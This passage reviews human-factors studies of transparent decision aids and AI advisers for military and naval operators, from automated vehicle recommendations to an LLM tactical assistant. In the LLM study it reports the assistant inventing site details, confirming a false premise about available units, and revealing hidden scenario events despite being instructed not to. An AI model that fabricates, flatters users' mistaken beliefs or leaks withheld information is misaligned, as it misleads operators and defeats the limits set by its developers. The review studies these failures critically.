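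With level 3 displays, people rejected 76% of wrong advice when the aid was right on 65% of missions, but only 65% of it when the aid was right on 90%. At the higher reliability, people with level 2 displays rejected about as much (67%). The researchers attribute this to people looking less closely at the reasoning of an aid they had learned to trust. This is plausible, but the aid gave each person in the 90% group wrong advice on at most 12 of 120 missions, and the test for whether transparency altered the effect of reliability was not significant. People also accepted about a third of the more reliable aid's wrong advice even when every error was visible on the screen.

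Higher stakes have sometimes helped people catch wrong advice. In an earlier experiment with a similar task, participants could check the advice with a calculator but lost money by doing so. When a mistake cost more, they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. But they checked less often when the display showed more reasoning, and their decisions were no more accurate, which suggests that they took the explanation as a substitute for checking. Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) also took more of the bonus for mistakes on some missions, but found no effect on accuracy. They doubt that this was because participants saw too little risk, since the earlier experiment used the same method.

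People in an operations room work under time pressure and do more than one task at once. Tatasciore and Loft (2025) found in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* that transparency did not offset the harm that time pressure does to people's use of advice, or the harm from doing a second task at the same time.

Another approach is to state how confident the aid is. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft gave half their participants a label on each recommendation, either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and explained that these meant 90% and 60%. When the aid was only somewhat confident, these participants caught more of its mistakes, but they also rejected more good advice, took longer and reported more workload. Over the whole session the two effects cancelled out, and participants with labels did no better than those without.

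Part of the explanation is that advice with a 60% chance of being right is still better to follow than to reject, so the label is a reason to check the advice more carefully but not enough on its own to justify rejecting it. The researchers contrast this with a study of pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft, in which the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. A pilot who rejected all of it would have been right 75% of the time. The confidence value that Schulze and colleagues plan to add to Cognitive Shadow will therefore probably help most if the software can identify cases in which it is more likely to be wrong than right.

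In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust did not fit the situation got a message telling them to take their time and check the display. The message made no difference to accuracy, but transparency again improved accuracy, speed and workload.

### Letting operators ask for the reasoning

Someone who asks for an explanation might read it more carefully than someone who always has it on the screen. Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this by letting participants choose between level 1 and level 3 on each mission. Opening the fuller display took no extra time and added little clutter, but participants chose it on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Thirty-three of the 161 participants never chose it.

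They opened it on missions they had rated as harder (5.5 out of 10 on average, against 3.9 for the others), so they had some sense of when they needed it. But they used the advice no more accurately than when the researchers chose the level for them, and in the first experiment they reported a higher workload. A mission can look easy when the aid has overlooked something, and perceived difficulty is then a poor guide to when checking is worthwhile.

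### Why the same display can help, mislead or just take time

Transparency helps most clearly when it saves the person some work. The level 3 graph contains more information than the level 2 graph, but people using it were faster. It shows adjusted scores side by side and uses symbols instead of sentences. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that this format is why their displays saved time while some earlier ones, which gave explanations in text, did not.

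*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of explanation and advice separately. Each of 142 students received no extra information, level 2 information or level 3 information, and did half the missions with a recommendation and half without. Recommendations raised the share of correct choices from 85% to 89%. With a recommendation, students who also had extra information got 91% right, significantly more than those without it. Without a recommendation, the extra information made no reliable difference to accuracy.

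Students who had the extra information to read also took longer to make a correct decision, 17.8 seconds against 14.2 for those without it. Most of the delay came from level 2, where they took 19.9 seconds, compared with 15.7 at level 3. When there was no recommendation, students with the information reported a higher workload. This is the clearest case in the series of an explanation that took more time and effort without improving the decision.

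The conclusion that explanations work only alongside advice is less certain, because the difference between the situations with and without advice was not statistically significant. Students were slightly better at spotting false information when they had no recommendation (94% against 93%), which is weak support for the idea that advice stops people from thinking.

The aid recommended the right vehicle on 82.5% of missions, and the students had chosen correctly on 86% of their practice missions without any aid. This explains part of the benefit, because a person and an aid that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes can do better together than either alone, provided the person can tell which one is wrong. Explanations help at least some people do that. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) found that transparency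 improved the use of advice among participants who were good at controlling their attention, but not among the rest. An average gain across a crew may therefore include sailors who don't benefit from the display.

### The Army aviators

A US Army study seems to contradict the finding that transparency lowers workload. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 qualified Army aviators with an average of 2,590 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once on one screen: putting out warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on target and balancing fuel tanks. When a computer model estimated that their workload was too high, the software either suggested taking over one task or took it over without asking. In the "transparent" condition, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the limits at which the software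 would act, and gave aviators some control over how it decided.

The researchers report that the panel raised workload and made aviators worse at multitasking and watching the lights. They recommend leaving it off in demanding phases of flight. But their published averages do not fit this conclusion.

| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Workload on the NASA-TLX, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
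| Score for watching the lights | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Multitasking coefficient | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Awareness questions about what would happen next | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Awareness questions about what the situation meant | 0.78 | 0.70 |

These figures average the suggested and automatic takeovers and restore the original sign, which the researchers had reversed for scoring. The researchers say that a higher coefficient or light-watching score means better performance. If so, aviators with the panel did better on the only two workload measures that differed significantly and were far better at anticipating events, which is the opposite of what the researchers wrote in the report's summary. Aviators without the panel did better only on the questions about meaning.

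The reported increase in workload comes from an index that combines ten measures. The researchers first converted the measures into principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the originals. The direction of a component is arbitrary, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean more workload, and the index may be reversed as a result. A misprinted table would also explain the conflict. Until the researchers resolve it, the study is weak evidence that explanations increase operators' workload.

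Even if the reported result is right, the two kinds of experiment differ in ways that could account for it:

- The Australian participant makes one decision at a time and has nothing else to watch, whereas the aviator has to look away from four continuous jobs to read the panel.
- The Australian graph helps answer the question on the screen. The Army panel explains why the software wants to take over a job, which does not help an aviator balance the fuel.
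- Students are learning both the task and the display. Experienced aviators already have habits of scanning instruments, and a new panel may interrupt them.

No experiment has varied these one at a time, so it is unknown which matters most. The Army researchers suggest showing explanations on demand, but doing so brought no gain in the Australian experiments.

The Army result on takeovers is easier to accept. Aviators understood the situation better when the software suggested a takeover and waited for them to agree (0.84) than when it acted alone (0.64). Some of the questions were about which jobs had been automated, and people are more likely to remember automation they switched on themselves. The result slightly favours the Dutch "consent" level over the levels at which the machine acts first.

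### How naval the task is

The vehicle task has few maritime elements. Surface vessels are one of its three vehicle types, there are no underwater vehicles, and the maps show coast, countryside or city. The mission descriptions look military, but participants can ignore them because they don't affect the right answer. Participants don't plan routes, talk to other ships or deal with an enemy. The task's main link to the military is that Australian defence researchers advised on the displays.

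Some other studies come closer to the naval setting. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, paired an assistant that assigns uncrewed vehicles with a semi-autonomous system that holds a vessel in position. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite a handful of studies with experts, including one on ship navigation, that generally found better performance with transparency. The participants in those expert studies were civilian specialists or soldiers, and none directed a warship's uncrewed vehicles.

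The task resembles naval work more in the form of the decision than in the information available. An officer offered two plans, one marked as preferred, also has to weigh speed against detection while conditions change. But the student can see every fact the aid used and could work out the answer alone. A ship's officer may receive a recommendation based on sensor data or intelligence that is not on the screen, and would have no map to compare it with. As with the classification aids, the officer would also seldom learn afterwards whether the advice was right.

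## What serving operators ask of AI: design studies and surveys

Officers who seldom learn whether an aid's advice was right need other grounds for deciding how far to trust it. Several projects have asked people with experience at sea or at a radar console what they would want from AI before relying on it. Few of these people currently stand watches on a warship. They include military advisers at a government laboratory, former radar operators now in industry, merchant officers and a retired naval officer. Their answers help predict which aids crews will accept, but are weaker evidence of which aids will work. Two of the projects also had people use an aid or a mock-up of one, so their results can be compared with what people asked for.

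### Britain's Intelligent Ship

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran a project called Intelligent Ship to learn how a command team could work with several AI programs at once. Cooke and Tate (2023), in *Intelligent Ship Phase 2*, describe the first two of its three phases. In the first, which ended in November 2020, companies built a set of programs, which the project calls agents, and a network through which they could exchange data. In the second, the team connected ten new or improved agents, plus one from another Dstl programme, and had people use them in a simulated operations room near Portsmouth. These are some of the agents:

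| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| KNOT | Turns written naval orders into data that other agents can query |
| AFPO | Tests plans, predicts where contacts will go and raises an alert when events depart from the plan |
| TACNAV | Proposes courses that obey the collision regulations |
| IBIS | Ranks repairs after damage and estimates how long they will take |
| SYCOIEA | Rates threats and recommends responses |
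| CIAO | Settles conflicts between other agents' advice |

Several of these aids had learned from data, unlike most of those in the earlier experiments. AFPO uses a neural network, and IBIS and CIAO use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

The operators were Dstl's own military advisers, all experienced officers. They filled five posts, including commanding officer and air warfare officer, and each used one to three agents. In the scenario, a hostile force was blockading a strait, represented by the English Channel, and the ship went ahead of a carrier group to gather information. At the last of four evaluation events, the operators worked through half-hour episodes of planning, air defence and damage control. The agents worked separately in some runs and shared information over the network in others.

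After each episode, the operators rated their workload, situation awareness and trust. They felt less rushed when the agents were connected, and perhaps under less mental load. In the planning and transit episodes, however, they rated their awareness lower with the connected agents. Cooke and Tate suggest that the lower awareness may be a drawback of letting software work up the plan, which would fit the Australian finding that automation can reduce both workload and awareness.

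The order of the runs makes these results hard to interpret, and Cooke and Tate report it inconsistently. They write in one passage that the separate agents came first, and in another, about the planning and transit episodes, that the connected agents did. Practice could explain why the later runs felt less rushed if the separate agents came first, or why awareness was better in the later runs if the connected agents came first.

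The trust result is also odd. Operators scored lower on "propensity to trust" with the connected agents. The questionnaire measures this with statements such as "Automated systems generally work well". It is meant to be a person's general attitude, so it should not change much between one half-hour episode and the next. The connected agents may have put people off automation in general, or the ratings of so few people may vary from run to run. There were only five runs, and the operators never swapped posts, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of a post from that of the person in it. Cooke and Tate call the findings only "indicative".

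Cooke and Tate also explain why they did not try to show that the new system beat existing ones. The operators had years of practice with current equipment and very little with the agents, and the team had about two weeks to finish connecting the software, train the operators and run each event. Each company had designed its own screens, which probably added to the frustration. Cooke and Tate recommend that later work measure outcomes more directly. The published results do not include how often the team made the right decision.

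### Is it working, or still thinking?

During the project's first two events, operators kept asking one another aloud whether the system was doing what they had told it to do, because many agents worked in the background and gave little confirmation. The contractor built a dashboard to show the progress of each task, but the servers could not run it alongside the agents during the final event, so nobody knows whether it would have helped.

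Tate and Cooke describe a related problem in *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, written at the end of the project. Operators could not tell whether an agent had no plan or was still calculating one, which affected their trust and awareness. The crew of the Gettysburg faced a more dangerous version of this problem because they did not know that a missing friendly reply might come from a failing system. A status light could fix the laboratory problem but might not have helped the cruiser's crew, because software has to detect its own fault before it can report one.

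### When the agents disagree

Agents with different jobs will sometimes give conflicting advice. SYCOIEA might recommend turning the ship so that a weapon can bear on a target, while TACNAV recommends holding course to avoid a tanker. The project handled such conflicts through arbitration, in which another program compares the proposals and recommends one. In phase 2, CIAO did this for SYCOIEA and TACNAV. Most other jobs had only one agent, so there was little else to arbitrate.

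In phase 3, the researchers planned arbitration in layers. One program would choose between two navigation agents, a higher one would rank the surviving plans against limits such as available power, and a manager at the top would oversee the arbiters. The researchers compared four techniques (fixed rules, optimisation, reinforcement learning and Bayesian methods, which combine prior beliefs with new data) according to how fast, complex and explainable each decision needed to be.

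This spares the officer from having to choose between programs' plans in the middle of an attack. But disagreement between two programs is also a sign that a decision is difficult, and an officer who sees only the chosen plan misses that sign. Tate and Cooke want arbitration to be explainable, which might include showing the rejected plan. It is still unknown how operators respond when the arbiter picks the worse plan. After phase 2, Cooke and Tate listed the effects of arbitration on operators among the questions for later work, and the final paper reports no test of them.

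### Who decides

In Phase 3, the researchers started with the people, designing a team around the tasks involved in air defence and ignoring the Royal Navy's existing posts and ranks. They sorted decisions by time available, risk and complexity into three groups: those the software makes alone, those it makes together with a person, and those it only supports with information. They then went through an air-defence scenario looking for "hot-spots", moments when complexity or speed would put the team under most pressure.

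Tate and Cooke also think the division of work between operator and software should be able to change during a watch, as in the Dutch design. They compare this to driver assistance in cars, where drivers need to be certain what they are responsible for at any moment. They call for a clear policy on how and when the level of automation changes, but do not propose one. They suggest that in peacetime operators might need to take manual control at times, to keep up their skills and learn where the software fails.

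### The same software at sea

The Royal Navy had also tested SYCOIEA at sea in May 2021, along with a second program, Startle, during Formidable Shield, a NATO missile-defence exercise off Scotland and Norway. According to the Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021), the exercise involved more than 3,000 personnel, and the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster carried the software. Scott (2021), writing for the defence publisher Janes, reports that Startle eases the load on the people monitoring the air picture by giving them real-time alerts and recommendations, while SYCOIEA evaluates threats and assigns weapons for one ship or a whole force.

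Some of the exercise's missiles flew just above the sea at twice the speed of sound. If a ship's radar first detected one 15 nautical miles away, the crew would have about 40 seconds before impact, which helps explain the Navy's interest in speed.

The government's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* (2021), credits the software with improving early detection and speeding up engagements. It doesn't quantify either gain or describe a comparison with a crew working without the software. The Ministry of Defence also quoted Lieutenant Commander Adam Leveridge, HMS Lancaster's weapon engineer officer, who was responsible for the ship's weapon equipment. He called it "truly impressive" to watch the two programs assist people against a live missile. The announcement is evidence that the software ran aboard two warships and that at least one officer had a favorable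 opinion of it.

A firing exercise also leaves out the difficult part of air defence, which is telling threats from harmless aircraft. The crew already knows that missiles are coming and that the objects flying at the ship are targets. To find out whether Startle would have helped aboard the Vincennes, the Navy would need to run a trial in which most tracks are harmless and count the false alerts.

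### What radar operators want, and how they scored

Two master's theses at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, both written with the defence company Saab, examined in more detail what operators want. The operators they studied watch radar pictures of the air and sea, some from aircraft and some from the surface. Bung Tidblom and Jansson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Situation Awareness for AEW&C Operators*, studied crews of airborne radar aircraft. They judged four ideas most promising: a "talk-translation" tool, one that recognises formations, one that detects abnormal behaviour, and a timeline. All four gather or analyse information and leave the choice of action to the operator.

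Hallenberg and Palmgren (2025), in *Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces*, interviewed five Saab employees who had used command and control systems in the military. All five described their work as finding anomalies, which requires knowing what normal looks like. The researchers then mocked up displays on which an AI would highlight the important contacts, rank them in a list or choose what to show in separate windows. No AI had been built, so they decided by hand what it would have highlighted and told participants to assume that the AI was right.

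The operators still doubted the AI. They kept asking what the priorities were based on, and wanted to be able to override the AI or switch it off. Some thought it might work out what they needed to see now, but not how they were planning ahead. Human factors staff who tried some of the same displays rarely raised such doubts. The operators also asked for arrows to show how far a contact had moved up or down the list. The window display had an obvious problem. People could follow one window changing by itself, but two confused them, and when three changed at once they missed every change.

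For the final test, the researchers chose the highlighting, which they called a filter. Six people, five of them former operators, looked at a map with 150 contacts. Every ten seconds, black rings appeared around five contacts, which the participant had to click. With the filter on, three of the five were enlarged, while the other two faded into the background with everything else. In some rounds, participants also listened to a series of letters and had to notice when one matched the letter before it (the easier version) or the letter two places back (the harder one).

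| Extra listening task | Scored higher with the filter | Scored higher without | Tied | Which felt more under control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0 | Without the filter, or no difference (all six) |
| Easier | 3 | 3 | 0 | No clear pattern |
| Harder | 4 | 1 | 1 | With the filter |

With no extra task, people felt at least as much in control without the filter as with it, although four of the six scored higher with it. If Saab had relied on a survey after those rounds, the results would have favored dropping the filter. People also overestimated how much the harder version of the listening task affected them. When they did only that task, each person got at most one fewer match out of six on the harder version than on the easier one, but they rated their own performance 20% to 70% lower.

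Hallenberg and Palmgren conclude that the filter helps under high load, but six people are too few to establish this. If the filter made no difference, at least four of the five people whose scores differed with and without it would still score higher with it about 19% of the time.

The total score can also rise while people get worse at finding the faded contacts. Over a one-minute round, 18 of the 30 ringed contacts were enlarged and 12 were faded, and people found nearly all of the enlarged ones but had trouble with the faded ones. Without the filter, a person might find 20 of the 30, or two-thirds of each kind. With it, the same person might find all 18 enlarged contacts but only four of the 12 faded ones. The total would rise to 22, but the share of faded contacts found would fall from two-thirds to one-third. If the software fades the contact that matters most, the crew is worse off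 than without it, and the test's scoring would not show that mistake.

Before this test, the researchers told participants which factors the AI used, such as altitude, speed and type of mission, to head off doubts raised in the interviews. They had not decided which factors a real AI would use. An explanation can evidently meet an operator's request for reasons without giving any grounds to trust the AI.

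### Merchant officers on reliability and lost skill

Jirak and colleagues (2026) at the University of Antwerp surveyed a larger group about a different task, avoiding collisions, in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*. They recruited professional seafarers and nautical students through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni. The project had Belgian defence funding, but the scenarios contained no enemy. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 finished it. About half of those who finished were captains or officers of the watch, and half of those who stated their experience had more than six years at sea.

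Participants looked at still images of radar and chart displays, first of a simple encounter and then of a crowded one with a fishing boat and a buoy nearby. They wrote down what they would do, then saw advice from a "maritime assistant", a name the researchers chose partly to avoid a negative reaction. Scores showed how much speed and rudder had counted towards the advice. This study had no working AI either. The researchers had prepared the advice in advance, and it was always correct.

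The participants mostly disagreed that the assistant was suspicious or unreliable, but were neutral about whether they could trust it. Their trust was the same in both scenarios. Most said that the assistant had not changed what they intended to do, but their own answers had generally been right and the assistant's was too, so they had little reason to change them. The survey therefore can't show how these officers would react to advice that contradicted them, whether it was right or wrong.

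The eight questions about explanations are hard to use. The researchers reversed the scoring of two because answers to them tended to be the opposite of answers to the other six, and even then the set was only moderately consistent (0.63 and 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Someone who finds the advice easy to understand may not find it useful, so a single average score for explanations would mean little.

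In written comments, participants worried about failed sensors, jamming and false GPS signals, and doubted that the assistant could handle a series of encounters that affect one another. One feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and others expected junior officers never to learn to judge traffic on their own. Yet participants also hoped that the assistant would give young officers confidence. An officer who checks every judgement against the assistant may gain confidence but learn less.

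Jirak and colleagues do not report how many people raised each concern, so the comments can't be ranked. One hundred people dropped out, most within ten minutes, so those who finished may be unusually interested in technology. The researchers acknowledge that still images may have contributed to the dropouts.

### What officers demand and what people do

In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, an essay of July 2026, John Babick sets out what a warship's executive officer (XO), its second-in-command, should demand of AI. His first demand is that the AI run on the ship without any outside connection. This is sensible, because warships do lose their satellite links and sometimes have to stop transmitting. But Babick is a retired naval officer who works for the company EdgeRunner and has experience deploying AI that runs on local hardware, so the demand also favours his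 own line of work.

His other demands overlap with those of the Swedish operators and the Belgian seafarers. He wants the AI to show its reasoning, trace it to the source data, state its uncertainty and measurably reduce the crew's work. He also wants the crew to be able to manage without it. Most of the uses he recommends are for maintenance, reports, emergency procedures and training. He mentions tracking in the operations room mainly as an example of something sailors might forget how to do unaided.

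Almost everyone in these studies who wanted anything from AI wanted to know its reasons, but measured behaviour supports this wish only in part. In the Australian experiments, reasons helped people accept good advice but did not help them reject bad advice, and people who could ask for reasons mostly did not. For navigators, *From Sea to System* (Jirak, Maes and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments on sea-traffic tasks in which explanations improved some kinds of awareness but not others.

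The power to override is also less useful than people expect, because the operator must first notice that something is wrong. The trained sonar operators could reject any of the software's circles, yet even in the daytime they accepted more than a quarter of the wrong ones.

Babick wants an AI to fail "loudly enough that watch standers notice before the gap becomes a hazard". Engineers can meet this demand when a program crashes or a sensor is lost, but not fully when a classifier is confidently wrong, because nothing in its output marks the failure. Babick himself expects such errors.

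The sharpest disagreement is over working without the software. Before a ship adopts any AI tool, Babick wants its XO to ask what manual process exists if the tool fails, and whether watchstanders have trained to work without it. As a warning, he cites GPS, which he says eroded the fleet's skill in navigating by the stars within a generation. Tate and Cooke expect that a manual fallback may eventually become impossible, because the systems will be too complex or the crews too small. If they are right, a navy that cuts crews because AI does the work would also give up Babick's safeguard. A crew that keeps its skills by working one watch in five by hand gives up a fifth of the aid's benefit, which a ship can easily accept in peacetime but may not want to in a crisis.

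Operators' opinions still matter because they affect whether an aid gets used. Wong, Chiou and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming for the U.S. Navy*. Many submariners ignored a new display in their combat system in the early 2010s, reportedly because their instructors, who were retired chiefs, saw no need for anything so fancy. More recently, sailors who received a poorly tested AI prototype distrusted it at once, and still did after two weeks of use and several software fixes. A warship's crew could therefore reject a good aid because of early faults.

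The same paper describes a workshop at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific in San Diego, where 23 human factors and computer scientists and three active-duty sailors narrowed the National Academies' list of 57 research objectives to five priorities. The most urgent were measures of how well people and AI work together, and places to test them. Deciding how to share tasks came next. Longer-term goals were AI that is aware of its human teammates, and development teams that combine several disciplines. Because so few participants were sailors, the ranking mostly reflects researchers' views. It doesn't include the override switches or offline operation that people with operational experience asked for elsewhere.

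The same centre has since planned experiments on two of its own prototypes, one of them a planning aid for uncrewed vehicles. Wong, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Challenges of Human-AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems*, explain that sailors are in short supply, realistic locations make a scenario classified, and realistic planning would take weeks. They intend to run three groups almost in parallel: students will try many variations, Navy civilians who know the work will test the promising ones, and active-duty sailors will confirm the results. The scenarios will range from an unclassified disaster-relief mission to the classified ones that Navy schools use for training.

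The plan would show whether a benefit found with students also appears among sailors, which few of the earlier experiments could show. But if a design must do well with students before sailors see it, the Navy may discard one that helps only people with years of experience.

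## A language-model adviser in a tactical simulation

Many of the operators in those interviews and surveys wanted an aid that could explain itself. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, can do this in ordinary sentences and answer follow-up questions. It can also suggest a plan (a "course of action" in military terms) without engineers having to list every possible move beforehand. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, tested whether such an adviser helps someone busy defending a site. Most of the team worked for the simulation company CAE, and one member came from Dstl, the British laboratory behind Intelligent Ship.

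Participants guarded a simulated secure site beside a waterway, in research funded by the UK's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority. Each had one drone, one patrol boat, one security guard, one armed response unit and one emergency vehicle. Possible threats appeared on the map at set times, and participants had to send a unit to learn the details. If the drone reported that a suspicious person was a lost civilian, for example, the participant would then send the guard to help. Other incidents were attacks, hazards or false alarms, and some needed more than one unit. The task is closer to protecting a harbour than to air defence, but as with unknown aircraft, participants had to divide limited resources among contacts that might or might not be dangerous.

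### Three models with different speeds

The developers divided the assistant's work among three OpenAI models.

| Job | Model | What it worked from | What it produced | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | o1 | Goals, rules, available units, the scenario's list of threats, and US Army manuals | A full plan, which participants never saw | About two minutes, once, at the start |
| Next step | o1-mini | The plan and the simulator's log of events | A suggestion when the log changed, such as which unit to send | Up to about ten seconds |
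| Conversation | GPT-4o | The output of the other two and the conversation so far | Answers to typed questions | Not reported |

The o1 model reasons at length before answering, so the developers ran it once, before the action started, to produce a plan. The lighter o1-mini then only had to adapt that plan to the current situation. A lockout period kept o1-mini from giving new advice too often.

A ten-second wait for a suggestion is slow for air defence, though it may be acceptable for a site guard. An aircraft at 500 knots covers about 1.4 nautical miles in that time. In Calfee and Rowe's simulation, a crew has 72 seconds between questioning such an aircraft and warning it. The wait would use about a seventh of that time, and the officer would still have to read the suggestion. During the two minutes needed for a full plan, the aircraft would cover almost 17 nautical miles.

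The assistant's planning model received the list of threats before the run began, an advantage no real adviser would have. The assistant was also seriously handicapped, because the simulator did not give it the positions of units or threats and it could not work out which unit was nearest.

### What the assistant did to performance

The ten participants were CAE employees in Britain, with an average age of 45 and no military experience. Each did four runs, completing an easy and a hard version both with and without the assistant. The easy version had five threats, one after another over ten minutes, and the hard version had 14 that could overlap. The order of the runs varied between participants. The assistant's window stayed on the screen when it was off, so a change of layout can't explain the results, whereas it might explain those of the Canadian experiments that added a table.

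In an average run, people gave the assistant about four yes-or-no replies to its offers of more detail and typed only about one question of their own. They still looked at its window for about a fifth of the time, so they spent less time looking at the map and the event messages.

| Average result | Easy, alone | Easy, with assistant | Hard, alone | Hard, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
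| Threats resolved | 80.0% | 76.0% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Time until first investigated | 40.7 s | 47.5 s | 73.3 s | 73.1 s |
| Time from then until resolved | 69.1 s | 89.6 s | 64.1 s | 50.6 s |
| Time looking at the map | 362.5 s | 269.1 s | 386.3 s | 312.3 s |
| Time looking at event messages | 112.7 s | 73.6 s | 92.3 s | 64.7 s |
| Time looking at the assistant | – | 108.9 s | – | 91.8 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |
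| Usability score | 75.0 | 72.0 | 67.0 | 61.5 |

In the hard version, participants sent a unit to about 9.4 of the 14 threats with the assistant, compared with about 11.7 without it. The difference is statistically significant, and the published test implies a true drop of between 8 and 25 percentage points. Price and colleagues attribute the drop to distraction in the body of the paper, but in the abstract they report only that the assistant brought no measurable improvement, and in the conclusion they call performance comparable across conditions.

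Participants resolved about six of the 14 threats either way. They had only one unit of each kind, and a unit had to stay with a threat until it was dealt with, so the number of units may have limited how many they could resolve. If so, looking at two more threats would not have led to more resolutions. Looking at fewer threats would still matter on a warship, because a crew that never investigates a contact doesn't know whether it was dangerous.

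The investigation times were nearly equal (73.3 and 73.1 seconds), but they include only the threats that participants investigated. If each neglected threat counted as a delay of 200 seconds, the averages in the hard version would be about 94 seconds without the assistant and 115 with it.

Some of the statistics need caution. The analyses of variance have 36 degrees of freedom, which would fit 40 independent runs, but the same ten people did all 40. Some F values are also far too small for their reported p-values. The result on investigated threats is more reliable because it comes from a test that compares each person with themselves. The finding of no effect on resolved threats is weak because a study of ten people could easily miss a moderate gain.

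### Workload and trust

Participants rated their overall workload higher with the assistant, though not significantly (p = 0.087). Their ratings of time pressure rose significantly, from 30.5 to 53.0 in the easy version and from 73.5 to 77.5 in the hard one. In the easy version, people who would otherwise have had time to spare were following a stream of text. Price and colleagues point out that the whole system was new to the participants, so the assistant was one more thing to learn.

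They also write that the assistant harmed people's trust and their view of the system's usability, which goes further than their data. The difference in usability could be due to chance, and the trust questionnaire covered only the runs with the assistant. On that questionnaire, trust fell from 70.0 in the easy version to 52.5 in the hard one, and ratings of reliability fell from 79.5 to 62.0. Nobody counted how often the advice was right in each version, so it is impossible to tell whether people were noticing worse advice or growing impatient with it.

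### Invented facts and broken rules

The researchers, who belonged to the team that developed the assistant, read the logs and judged most of its advice credible. For example, it proposed sending the armed unit to a hostile intruder and using the drone to watch for others. Their review did not produce an error rate, so it can't establish whether the assistant was reliable enough to be worth using.

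In the logs, the assistant also made up facts. When asked about the site's layout, it said the main entrance was on the north side, beside the main access road, although a body of water lies to the north. The developers had given it only a general description of the site, and in other replies it acknowledged that it did not know. When asked whether more armed units were available, it said there were, although its instructions listed only one.

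The mistake about armed units is the more worrying kind for a command team, because the assistant confirmed an assumption in the question. Aboard the Vincennes, several people already believed that the aircraft was an F-14. An adviser that tends to agree with its user would have given them fluent support for that belief.

Participants could also get the assistant to list every event in the scenario, or to reveal the next one, because the planning model had read the scenario files. The developers had noticed this during development and instructed the model not to do it, but the instruction worked better with some versions of the models than with others. It would be safer to keep such information out of the model's reach, which Price and colleagues suggest as one option. This matters for navies because a combat system holds information that not everyone on watch is cleared to see.

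### What a newer model would change

OpenAI has since replaced o1, o1-mini and GPT-4o with far stronger models. A current model would probably make up less information, follow its instructions more closely and produce a better plan in the same time. The study is therefore poor evidence of how good a language model's tactical advice can be today.

Other faults came from the design around the models. A stronger model would still lack the units' positions unless the simulator supplied them, and its advice would still appear as dense text in a separate window. In the hard version, participants spent 92 seconds looking at the assistant, long enough to read about 370 words at an ordinary speed of about four words a second. Better advice may be worth that time, but people wouldn't read it any faster. The Canadian aids also distracted people from the main task, even though they used no language model.

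The site-protection task may also have been too easy for advice to help much, since the right answer was nearly always to send a suitable unit and leave it there.

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model. The closest study is *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (Oveisi and Manjunatha, 2026), which does not name the model used. Thirteen people at Oklahoma State University steered through a grid of rooms looking for victims. In two of their three 15-minute runs, they could press a key to get written directions. With this help they earned more points and rescued more victims per step, but they did not save significantly more victims in total.

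The language model may have contributed little to the gain. Participants lost 20 points for picking up a dead victim, and each request also showed them the victims' health for five seconds. They could not see this information in the run without help. Ordinary software had already worked out which victims were reachable and could still be saved, so the model mostly put that answer into words.

The eye-tracking results agree with the CAE study. People looked less at the game and more at the chat window when they had help. If the published coefficients are shares of viewing time, the share spent on the game fell by about 18 percentage points among people who had done worse on earlier tests of attention and visual search, and by about seven among those who had done better. Oveisi and Manjunatha call these groups novices and experts, though the labels reflect test scores, not search-and-rescue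 experience. They believe the second group kept checking the advice against the scene. The experiment did not test whether this would help them catch bad advice, because it did not deliberately include any.

Instead of presenting text, an aid can draw the operator's attention to the right place on the main display. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), whose participants were mostly students with military training, an aid driven by an eye tracker improved performance in a simulated drone command post. But *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026) reports that cues which sped up the detection of events did not speed up decisions, and therefore proposes adding recommended courses of action. The CAE result suggests that these recommendations could use up some of the attention that the cues save.

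Serving personnel have tried language models mainly for looking things up. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) describes a tool that ran offline and answered questions from one chapter of a public manual on fighter tactics. Every Brazilian Air Force pilot on the small panel gave it the highest rating for speed compared with finding the passage by hand. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) reports a pilot test with four of the same air force's image analysts. Both projects show that forces can run such tools offline, which Babick requires of AI aboard a destroyer, but consulting a reference book is a very different task from making decisions under attack.

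### Prompts for novice firefighters

A study of damage control, which is fighting fires and flooding aboard ship, shows how much the form of advice can matter. In *Impact of Decision-Support Tools on Novice Workload in VR*, Yu, Rowan and colleagues (2025) tested 33 students and civilian staff at the US Naval Postgraduate School who had no more than basic damage-control training. Wearing a virtual-reality headset, each participant led a fire team in a smoke-filled mess or engine room. They had to choose how to fight the fire, watch for reignition, cut electrical power, clear flammable material, report casualties and monitor four teammates' air supply.

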